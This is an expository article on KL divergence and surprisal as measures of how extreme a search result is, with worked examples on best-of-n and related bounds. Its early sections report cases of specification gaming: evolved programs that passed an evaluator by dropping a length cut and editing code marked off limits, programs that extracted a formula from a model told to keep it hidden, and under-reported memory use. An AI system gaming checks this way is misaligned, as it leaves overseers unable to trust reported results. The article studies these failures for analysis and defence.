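# KL divergence and surprisal as measures of how extreme a search result is

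## Searching a base model for a high-scoring plan

KL divergence and surprisal are quantities from information theory that measure departure from a reference probability distribution. In research on AI systems, the reference is often a language model's ordinary output, and the departure comes from a search, which is a procedure that generates or compares candidate outputs and returns one. Researchers care about the size of the departure because a search that pushes hard for a high score sometimes returns an output that nobody wanted. KL divergence describes the search procedure as a whole, while surprisal describes the single output it returned, and the two values can differ greatly for the same search.

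"Plan" here means any output, such as an essay, a proof, a computer program or a list of actions.

### Base model, specification score, exploit

A base model is the probability distribution from which candidate outputs come before any search or selection takes place. The usual letter for it is P. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, set that detail aside and treat the model as something that assigns a probability to every whole response to a prompt. On this view P(x) is the chance that the model, given the task, produces exactly the output x. (Many writers use "base model" more narrowly, for a language model before any fine-tuning. In the sense used here a fine-tuned chatbot qualifies too, provided that nothing selects among its answers.)

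The search maximises a specification score, a number that stands in for what the designer wants. The score can come from a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how good people would find a response, or from ordinary code. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, the evaluator is deterministic code that runs each candidate program and scores it, for example by counting the edges in a graph the program has built. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the quality of the results.

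An exploit is an output that scores high on the specification but fails to do what the designer wanted. The US standards institute NIST asks that scoring functions in AI evaluations capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Exploits appear when scoring functions fail to do this. The definition concerns only the output, so an output can be an exploit even if no system meant to cheat.

### A missing slice

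Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, documented an unusually clean exploit. A language model reading a prompt stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which for long prompts can take up about as much memory as the model itself. Poudel and colleagues wanted a rule for discarding most of the cache while keeping the entries that matter. They searched for one by program evolution, in which a language model edits a program, an evaluator runs the result and scores it on a benchmark of long-context tasks, and the better programs become starting points for further edits.

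In one group of four runs, each of 500 iterations, the programs had to discard 83% of the cache. Two of the runs reported a score of 95.6, the same as a model that discards nothing, because their winning programs discarded nothing. These programs sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last, but an edit had removed the code `[-k:]`, which should then have cut the list down to those k. The programs therefore returned the complete list, and the evaluator kept every token on it without checking the list's length.

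Poudel and colleagues added the check, restored the missing code and retested both programs at a somewhat harsher setting that required removing 88% of the cache. The two programs had the same reported score before, but in this test one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The best rule in the study scored 84.6, and no compression scored 95.7.

The omission reappeared in a later, longer run. At iteration 1,073, the best program was genuine and scored 90.70. By iteration 1,264, selection on the score had replaced it with a program that lacked the slice and scored 95.61. This time the edit changed code that a comment marked as off limits, but the editing model's default prompt did not mention the restriction and the software did not enforce it.

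Other searches have had similar gaps. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for caching rules in which the candidates under-reported the extra memory they used. They scored gains of 3% to 5.1% over a simple first-in, first-out rule despite exceeding their memory budget. Georgiev and colleagues had programs identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that knew the answer and had been told not to reveal it. The best programs ended up optimising how quickly they could get the model to reveal the formula.

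### Why anyone measures how unusual an output is

One added line of code fixes the flaw in a length check. Learned scores are harder to fix because nobody can list in advance all the outputs they misjudge. Yu and colleagues instead give a general account of where the errors occur. A reward model is roughly accurate on typical responses because they resemble its training data. As a search considers more candidates, it picks more atypical ones, and these may score high because of some surface feature unrelated to quality.

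Their measurements fit this account. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer test questions, and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and fell to 71.5% at 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network on the model's ordinary answers, so that its prediction error would be small for familiar-looking answers and large for strange ones, and subtracted a penalty for strangeness from the reward. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the least strange answer did better still on the reasoning tasks, at 22.1%. This is decent evidence that strangeness helps predict where the reward model's score fails,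 although strangeness here is a network's prediction error, not a probability under the base model.

The same thing can happen when the scorer is a safety classifier. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them by satisfying an objective as written but not as intended. In one account, an evolutionary search was testing a language model for unsafe behaviour. A researcher on the project recalled that the search's prompts were so unlike normal text that they confused both the model and the classifier, which began to label safe replies as unsafe.

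Distance from the ordinary can serve only as a warning sign, because an unusual result may be a good one. Dharna and colleagues also retell how the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, which went against everything that players learn from childhood and helped to win the game. And an exploit may look quite ordinary, since any programmer or language model might leave five characters out of a program by accident.

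### Logarithms, nats and entropy

Whole outputs have tiny probabilities, which is why this subject runs on logarithms. If a language model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.01, and its log probability is the sum of their logarithms:

ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1 = −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.61 (before rounding, ln 0.01 = −4.605).

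When the logarithms are natural, as here, the unit is the nat. An output that is one nat less probable than another is less probable by a factor of e, about 2.72. Computer scientists often prefer logarithms to base 2, whose unit is the bit, and the conversion is

1 nat = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average, over the distribution's own outputs, of minus the log probability: H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of

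−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33 nats,

less than half the 0.69 nats of a fair coin, because its result is easier to guess. For a language model, entropy gives a sense of what counts as normal. A text of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log probability of about −347 nats, and there need be nothing odd about the text. It is merely long.

### Best-of-n and deterministic search

The simplest search over a base model is best-of-n, which draws n outputs independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the most widely used way to steer a language model as it answers, without further training. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe how this kind of selection can raise the estimated reward by exploiting flaws in the reward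 model, with no real gain in quality. This is called reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines it as the case where, beyond some strength of search, the true reward falls while the score and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising.

Best-of-n is a randomised search. Two runs on the same task will probably return different outputs because they draw different candidates. The search therefore has its own distribution over outputs, usually written Q. Some variants also randomise the final choice. Soft best-of-n, for instance, is most likely to choose the highest-scoring candidate but can choose a lower-scoring one.

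A deterministic search always returns the same output for the same task, so its output distribution Q puts probability 1 on that output and 0 on all others. For example, an exhaustive search scores every possible output and returns the top one. A search can still be random when its scorer is deterministic. AlphaEvolve's evaluator gives a program the same score every time, but the programs evolve partly by chance, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that this may make individual runs harder to reproduce.

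P is also harder to define for evolutionary searches. The prompt for the language model that proposes edits includes earlier winners, so selection has already influenced its later proposals. A base model has to exclude that influence. One reasonable choice is the distribution of programs that the same language model would write from the initial program alone, with no scores fed back, but other choices would give different numbers. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because every candidate is drawn directly from P.

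### The million-plan example

Suppose that a base model can produce exactly 1,000,000 plans, each with a probability of one in a million. Its entropy is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. Each plan has a different specification score. The 1,000 highest-scoring plans are all exploits, and the other plans are not.

The assumption about the top 1,000 is a strong one, because real exploits are not grouped so neatly. But it gives a simple example of the worry, which is a score that is misleading only at the extreme.

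Without any search, the base model picks an exploit 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n returns one whenever at least one of its n draws lands in the top 1,000, since any exploit outscores every other plan. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Number of draws (n) | Chance that best-of-n returns an exploit |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An exhaustive search always returns the top plan, which is an exploit. A procedure that picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans also always returns an exploit, but which one varies from run to run.

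KL divergence measures how far a search procedure has moved from the base model, while surprisal measures how unusual a particular plan is under that model. KL divergence depends on all of Q, including plans the procedure could have returned but didn't, and for best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of P(x), so it depends only on the probability the base model gives the returned plan x. Suppose the exhaustive search and the random pick from the top 1,000 return the same plan, and the base model gives that plan a probability of one in a million. Its surprisal is the same in both cases, but the exhaustive search has moved further from the base model because it puts all its probability on one plan, while the random pick spreads it over a thousand.

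## KL divergence: how far the whole procedure has moved

The KL divergence of a search from its base model is an average over everything the search might return. (The letters stand for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951.) For each output x, divide the search's probability Q(x) by the base model's probability P(x) and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, counting each output in proportion to how often the search returns it:

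KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x)).

Each output's term in the sum is positive if the search makes that output more likely than the base model does, and negative if the search makes it less likely. The total is never negative, and is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. If the search can return an output the base model never produces, the divergence is infinite.

### A coin with a preferred side

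Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a base model with only two outputs, each with probability one half. The score prefers one of them. Best-of-2 returns the worse output only when both draws come up worse, which happens a quarter of the time, so Q gives the two outputs probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.75 ln (0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln (0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

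KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead of the search's gives KL(P‖Q) = 0.144 nats. For a search, KL(Q‖P) is the useful order because it averages over the outputs the designer will actually get.

### Adding up over steps

The probability of a long output is a product of step-by-step probabilities, so the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is a sum with one term per step. The KL divergence of the whole output is therefore the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the partial outputs that the search reaches. If a search runs best-of-2 on each of 100 independent coin flips, its total divergence is 13.1 nats, even though no single flip has moved very far from fair.

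This matters for searches that select as they go, such as blockwise best-of-n, which draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best one, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is at most the best-of-n figure for one block (derived below) times the expected number of blocks. For best-of-4 on each of ten blocks, this upper bound is 6.4 nats. Selecting among complete responses would take about 1,600 candidates to reach the same bound, while the blockwise search generates only as much text as four complete responses. The amount of text a search generates is therefore a poor guide to how far it can move from the base model.

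### Relabelling and merging outputs

The divergence depends only on the probabilities of the outputs, not on what the outputs look like. Replacing every plan with a unique code number would not change it, nor would translating every plan into French, as long as no two plans ended up with the same translation.

Merging outputs, such as by giving two plans the same code number, can lower the divergence between Q and P but never raise it. This is the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, explain that transforming data can only reduce one's ability to tell two distributions apart. For example, someone who learns only whether each returned plan was an exploit has less evidence about whether a search was running than someone who reads the plans.

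### No single output has a KL divergence

The divergence is easiest to calculate for a search that draws from the base model until an output reaches a threshold score, then returns that output. Beirami and colleagues call this search rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of the base model's outputs reach the threshold, the search makes each of them 1/w times as likely and all others impossible. The logarithm of this ratio is the same for every output the search can return, so the divergence is ln(1/w).

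In the million-plan example, a threshold that only the top 1,000 plans reach gives w = 0.001 and a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. This divergence describes the whole procedure, so it is the same whether a particular run succeeds on its first draw or its five-thousandth. Beirami and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from a single run: if the run stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence on average over many runs. A single estimate is noisy, since a run that succeeds on its first draw gives zero even though the procedure is 6.9 nats from its base model.

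A search that picks at random from the 1,000 *lowest*-scoring plans also has a divergence of 6.9 nats, and it never returns an exploit. KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed but not in which direction. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) likewise notes that several fine-tuned language models could have the same KL divergence and behave in radically different ways. In the paper's experiments, response length varied a lot, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this.

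Researchers use KL divergence anyway, for decent reasons. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from 2022, treats it as the measure of how much optimisation a search has done. Beirami and colleagues say a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the base model has largely kept its abilities. Many fine-tuning methods therefore maximise the score minus a penalty proportional to the divergence. But OpenAI cautions that "not all nats are equal", since at small divergences best-of-n used nats more efficiently than reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs).

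### Best-of-n as the largest of n uniform draws

The divergence of best-of-n has a short formula. To derive it, we order all possible outputs from lowest to highest score and give each one a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability under the base model. Drawing from the base model is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the interval and returning the output whose stretch contains it. A point at 0.9 stands for an output that scores higher than roughly 90% of what the base model produces.

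Best-of-n picks n such points and keeps the largest, M. All n points lie below t with probability tⁿ, so M has the density n tⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1 everywhere. The ratio of the two densities at M is n Mⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average of its logarithm:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln M).

The remaining average is easy to find. The chance that −ln M exceeds some positive number s is the chance that M is below e⁻ˢ, which is e⁻ⁿˢ. A quantity whose chance of exceeding s shrinks in this way (an exponential distribution) has an average of 1/n, so ln M averages −1/n, and

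KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is zero for n = 1, because drawing once involves no search. It is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 3.6 nats for n = 100.

A search that always picked at random from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a divergence of exactly ln n. OpenAI points out that one might guess the same for best-of-n, since it does something similar. But when n is large, all the draws in best-of-n miss the top 1/n about 37% of the time, and the search returns something lower. This makes its divergence nearly one nat less than ln n.

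The divergence grows slowly, since each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 draws, so it recommends other methods for heavier optimisation.

### Why the formula is an upper limit

For the coin, the formula overstates the KL divergence. It gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, where the true figure is 0.13, and 1.40 nats for best-of-10, where the true figure is 0.69. Researchers treated the formula as exact for several years, and Beirami and colleagues list six earlier works that did so.

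The error comes from treating each point on the interval as a separate output. An output with base probability P(x) occupies a stretch of that length, from a to b, and best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Within the stretch, M falls more often near b than near a. The derivation above counts this unevenness as movement away from the base model, but it doesn't affect what the search returns, because every point in the stretch gives the same output.

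The proof by Beirami and colleagues turns this into an inequality. They take one stretch at a time and compare its share of the formula with its share of the true divergence. The difference equals bⁿ − aⁿ multiplied by another KL divergence, the one between M's position within the stretch and a uniform position there. No KL divergence is negative, so no stretch's share of the formula is too small. Adding up the stretches gives

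KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same limit from the data-processing inequality. Many points map to the same output, and merging points in this way cannot increase a divergence. Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite number of outputs, no two with the same score. In many cases Mroueh needs neither assumption, which is useful because scorers often produce ties. He also shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs and their scores vary continuously, so that no single score has positive probability.

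Ties can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a scorer only passes or fails a program, and half of the base model's programs pass. A search that picks at random among the passing candidates is then equivalent to the coin example, and its divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however many programs it draws.

### Repeated samples

Beirami and colleagues also work out how large the error can be. The true divergence falls short of the formula by at most

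2n(n − 1) Σ P(x)².

The sum Σ P(x)² is the chance that two independent draws from the base model are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the whole expression is four times the expected number of matching pairs. So the formula is accurate when repeated samples are unlikely. This holds if no output has a probability above δ and n²δ is far below 1.

Long responses meet this condition easily. The 500-token text described earlier, where each token has probability one half, has a base probability of around 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Short answers often fail it. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. For "What is the capital of France?", which the model answers in few different ways, the formula was already loose when n was about 20.

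They propose an estimate for such cases that also uses the base probability of the returned output. It followed the true divergence closely in their examples. They conjecture that on average it never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of randomly generated cases were consistent with this, but they have no proof. The later paper *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) adopts the corrected reading of the old formula and uses it as an upper limit.

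Soft best-of-n, which sometimes returns a candidate other than the top one, needs its own analysis. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on its divergence from the base model. The limit depends on n and on how strongly the procedure prefers high scores, and it is looser than the one for ordinary best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a simpler guarantee. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches a fixed distribution, which multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of its score and rescales the results to sum to 1. At any finite n, soft best-of-n diverges less from the base model than that distribution does, so fixing the strength of the preference caps the divergence however many candidates are drawn.

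### What a KL limit guarantees about exploits

Suppose a designer knows that a search has a small KL divergence. How often can it return an exploit?

Let ε be the probability that the base model produces an exploit, and p the probability that the search returns one. Merge all the outputs into two, "exploit" and "not an exploit". By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the merged distributions is no larger than the original:

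p ln (p/ε) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

The left side equals

p ln (1/ε) + (1 − p) ln (1/(1 − ε)) − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. The entropy of a coin is at most ln 2, so putting ln 2 in its place keeps it true as well. Rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln (1/ε).

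Gerchinovitz and colleagues use the same two steps to prove a more general version, for averages over several pairs of distributions. It belongs to the same family as Fano's inequality, a classical result about how often statistical tests must fail.

The guarantee covers every search procedure, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't require a list of the exploits, only their total probability under the base model. That total is still hard to estimate when the scorer is a learned reward model, because unrecognised exploits are hard to count.

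The limit on p falls slowly as exploits become rarer, because their base probability ε enters only through its logarithm. With a divergence of 3.6 nats, the limit is 62% when ε is one in a thousand and still 16% when ε is one in a trillion.

### The million-plan example again

Here exploits have a base probability of 0.001, and ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9. The exploit rate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, as before.

| Number of draws (n) | Exploit rate | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Exploit rate that the KL limit allows |
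|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 | 96% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | at most 8.2 | 100% (no limit) |

The condition about repeated samples holds at n = 100, where the chance of any match is about half a percent. At n = 10,000 we should expect about 50 matching pairs, so the condition no longer ensures that the formula is accurate. Even so, the formula is within a hundred-thousandth of a nat of the divergence calculated by summing over every plan. Repeats make the formula less accurate mainly when the *winning* output is likely to be drawn more than once, and a given plan has only a 1% chance of appearing at all in 10,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues also found that, for smaller uniform base models, the formula stayed close as long as n was far below the number of outputs.

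The last column is much less satisfactory. At n = 1 the search is identical to the base model, so its exploit rate is 0.1%, but the limit is 10%. The excess comes entirely from replacing the coin's entropy with ln 2. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically, without that shortcut, gives the correct 0.1%.

At n = 100 the shortcut makes almost no difference. The exact solution is 61.9% and the simple limit is 62.4%, both far above the true rate of 9.5%. The error here comes from the KL divergence itself, which is an average and can be the same for very different searches.

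To see this, imagine a rigged search that returns a random exploit 62% of the time and a random ordinary plan 38% of the time. Each exploit is now 620 times likelier than under the base model, and the logarithm of 620 is 6.43. Each ordinary plan is 0.38 times as likely, and the logarithm of that is −0.97. The divergence is

0.62 × 6.43 − 0.38 × 0.97 ≈ 3.6 nats,

about the same as for best-of-100. Any guarantee that rests on the divergence alone has to cover both searches, so it can't go below about 62%.

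With best-of-100, by contrast, only 0.34 of the 3.6 nats remain if the outputs are merged into two groups, exploits and ordinary plans. Nearly all of the other 3.3 nats come from preferring good ordinary plans to poor ones, which is what the designer wanted from the search. Best-of-100 also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, because it has only 100 chances to draw it. The rigged search makes every exploit 620 times as likely, and offsets this in the average log ratio by making ordinary plans less likely. A cap on the ratio for each plan, covered in a later section, limits exploits much more tightly than a cap on the average of its logarithm.

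A designer could still use KL divergence alone to guarantee a limit on exploits, but that would leave very little room to search. In this example, guaranteeing that no more than 1% of results are exploits would require a divergence below about 0.014 nats. Best-of-2 already has a divergence of 0.19 nats, even though it returns an exploit only 0.2% of the time.

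## Surprisal: how improbable the returned output was

The surprisal of an output x is minus the logarithm of its probability under the base model:

S(x) = −ln P(x).

An output that the base model produces every time has a surprisal of zero. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

The search's own distribution Q doesn't appear in the formula, so an auditor could work out a plan's surprisal without knowing what kind of search had found it. (For a deterministic search, the subject of the next section, the output's surprisal equals the KL divergence.)

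The auditor needs to specify P exactly, including the sampling settings. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, let their models choose only among the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Under that rule, any text containing a token from outside the list has zero probability and infinite surprisal. When they measured texts from other sources, they avoided this by replacing the least probable token on the list with the missing one. Two wordings of the same plan also generally have different surprisals, because P assigns probabilities to exact texts rather than to their meanings.

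### Why 500 nats can be ordinary

A long text is improbable merely because it is long. At an average of one nat per token, a 500-token text has a surprisal of 500 nats, and nearly any other text of that length sampled from the model would have about the same surprisal.

The total varies from one sample to the next. At each position, the token's surprisal differs from its expected value by an amount that averages zero, whatever came before. Deviations of this kind are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the length. Assume a standard deviation of 1.5 nats per token, which is a guess at a realistic value. For 500 tokens this gives

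√500 × 1.5 ≈ 34 nats.

If the totals follow a bell curve, about two thirds of ordinary samples have a surprisal between 466 and 534 nats. Real samples also differ in length, and 40 extra tokens would add about 40 nats.

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from its base model, whether the specification score is unrelated to surprisal or rewards it. A 3.6-nat rise in the winning text's surprisal would be about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to detect in a single output. The actual change depends on the score. If the score is unrelated to probability, the winner's surprisal has the same distribution as that of a single draw. If the score simply rewarded high surprisal, the winner would average about 84 nats more than an ordinary sample, because the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

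### Typical outputs and the most probable output

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 to explain what samples from a language model look like. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 35.7 nats. A particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails has a surprisal of 61.1 nats, so it is about 100 billion times less probable. Yet 100 flips will give close to 70 heads, because about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences have exactly 70 heads and only one has 100.

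The 61.1 nats are also the entropy of the 100 flips. Outputs whose surprisal is close to the entropy are called typical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) states formally that, for long enough sequences of independent flips, nearly all the probability lies on sequences whose surprisal per flip is within any chosen tolerance of the entropy per flip. An output can be odd because its surprisal is too low. The all-heads sequence is as probable as any sequence can be, but its surprisal is about 6.5 standard deviations below the average, and a run of 100 heads would make most people suspect a different coin.

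Tokens in a text depend on one another, unlike coin flips. Mudireddy and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for this dependence. As a text grows, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew its tokens. They tested this on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the surprisal per token of each model's texts stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. Some of the longest texts were repetitive and ungrammatical, so a text can have typical surprisal and still be badly written.

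Mudireddy and colleagues then measured texts that Llama had not written. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT were each several standard deviations above the prediction. Coming from a different writer was enough to make their surprisal unusually high, without any search against Llama's probabilities.

Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* came out several standard deviations below. Llama had evidently memorised them, and for *Alice* it gave each next token a probability of about 99% on average. If each token had a probability of exactly 99%, 500 tokens would have a surprisal of only 5 nats, but Llama would still reproduce all 500 in less than 1% of attempts.

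### Searching for the most probable text

An early result in machine translation showed that the output with the lowest surprisal can be useless. Translation systems commonly used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and drops the rest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. On a standard English–German test set, that translation was empty for more than half of the sentences.

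Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long outputs tend to be less probable. If the empty translation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprisal is 6.9 nats. A good translation of 20 tokens, at half a nat per token, has a surprisal of 10 nats. Beam search usually missed the empty translation because it explored too little, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". A review from the same year, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), shows that translation quality peaked at a beam of 10 candidates and that wider beams produced translations that were too short.

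In open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, the usual failure was repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that searching for probable text produced bland, incoherent or looping text. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that when a model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

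Language models have improved greatly since 2019, but a milder form of the problem persists. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Their method aims to draw each text with probability proportional to P(x)⁴, which strongly favours low surprisal. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, a set of fairly easy maths problems, but showed no consistent gain on harder problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

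### Dividing by length

The obvious way to adjust for length is to divide the surprisal by the number of tokens. Researchers usually report the exponential of this average, called perplexity. A text that averages one nat per token has a perplexity of e, about 2.72, as if the model had chosen among 2.72 equally likely tokens at each step.

Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths comparable and removes the automatic advantage of the empty translation. It doesn't help against loops. If each further repetition adds only 0.01 nats per token, the average falls towards 0.01 as the loop continues, so a search for low perplexity would favour longer loops. Division also doesn't make selection easier to detect, because it shrinks the shift and the standard deviation by the same factor. In the 500-token example, the standard deviation falls from 34 nats to 0.067 nats per token,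 and a shift of 3.6 nats falls to 0.007 nats per token.

An average can also hide the one choice that matters. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2 nats. In a 500-token text that otherwise averages one nat per token, it raises the average by 0.016 nats, about a quarter of the standard deviation.

Changing a few tokens can substantially improve a reasoning model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Just forcing it to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

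These decisive tokens need not be improbable. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared the next-token distributions of a larger base model with those of two trained versions. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Where they differed, training had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already candidates. If the base model gives the decisive token a probability of 0.2, its surprisal is 1.6 nats, which would hardly stand out even in a token-by-token list of the text's surprisals.

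### Subtracting the entropy

A second correction subtracts the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution from each token's surprisal, then sums the differences over the output. The base model's own samples average zero on this measure, whatever their length, and memorised passages score below zero.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found that human text also centres near zero, word by word, under a language model. This can be consistent with the *Harper's* result because small differences add up over a long text. An average excess of 0.2 nats per token would be hard to notice in a plot of single words, but over 500 tokens it comes to 100 nats, about three standard deviations.

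The correction removes the 500 nats due to the text's length but not the random variation of 34 nats, so the effect of best-of-100 is still too small to see. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest a test for whether a given model wrote a text, which flags the text if its surprisal is more than three standard deviations above the entropy. With strings of about 1,000 tokens, this test distinguished Llama's writing from the magazine article and the ChatGPT text. It would be poor at detecting selection, because every candidate in best-of-n is an ordinary sample from the base model. If total surprisal follows a bell curve, the test flags about one in 740 ordinary samples. Even if best-of-100 selected purely for excess surprisal, the test would flag only about 13% of runs.

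Correcting along the text itself has another problem. If a search inserts nonsense early in a plan, the base model's predictions may become much less certain, which raises the entropy at the following positions. The correction then subtracts more, so strange text after the nonsense can look normal given the nonsense.

### A million plans with the same surprisal

In the million-plan example, every plan has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, whether or not it is an exploit. An auditor who measured only surprisal would record the same number for the base model and the exhaustive search.

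Subtracting the base model's entropy does not help, because the entropy is also 13.8 nats and the result is zero for every plan. Dividing by length does not help either, because it would separate long plans from short ones, and the example gives no reason to think that exploits are unusually long or short.

Surprisal would be informative if the base model gave exploits a lower probability than ordinary plans. If each exploit were 100 times less probable than an ordinary plan, its surprisal would be 4.6 nats higher. That difference would identify every exploit in this example, because the ordinary plans all have the same surprisal. Surprisal varies too much between 500-token texts for a 4.6-nat difference to identify exploits reliably there.

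### Move 37

Surprisal is more likely to stand out when the output is a single decision with few alternatives. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's account of the project, puts the chance of Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 9.2 nats. A 2016 statement from AlphaGo's makers, reproduced by History of Information, specifies that this was the chance "of being played by a human". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2015, says on Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's calculations.

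The base model here is a prediction of human play. That fits how AlphaGo learned, first from thousands of expert games and only later from games against versions of itself. At move 37, roughly 325 points on the board were still empty, and picking one of them at random has a surprisal of 5.8 nats. The predicted chance of a human choosing AlphaGo's point was about 30 times lower than the chance of picking it at random. A base model built from AlphaGo's later games against itself might have given a very different surprisal.

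Two games after AlphaGo won with Move 37, Lee Sedol played Move 78, which helped him win his only game of the match. According to Google DeepMind, it had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. People remember these two moves because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate how often an output with high surprisal is good. For that, we would also need to count the equally improbable moves that lost games.

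### Reasoning models against their base models

Reinforcement learning selects answers during training by making those that pass a check more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do, and some have used surprisal in their arguments.

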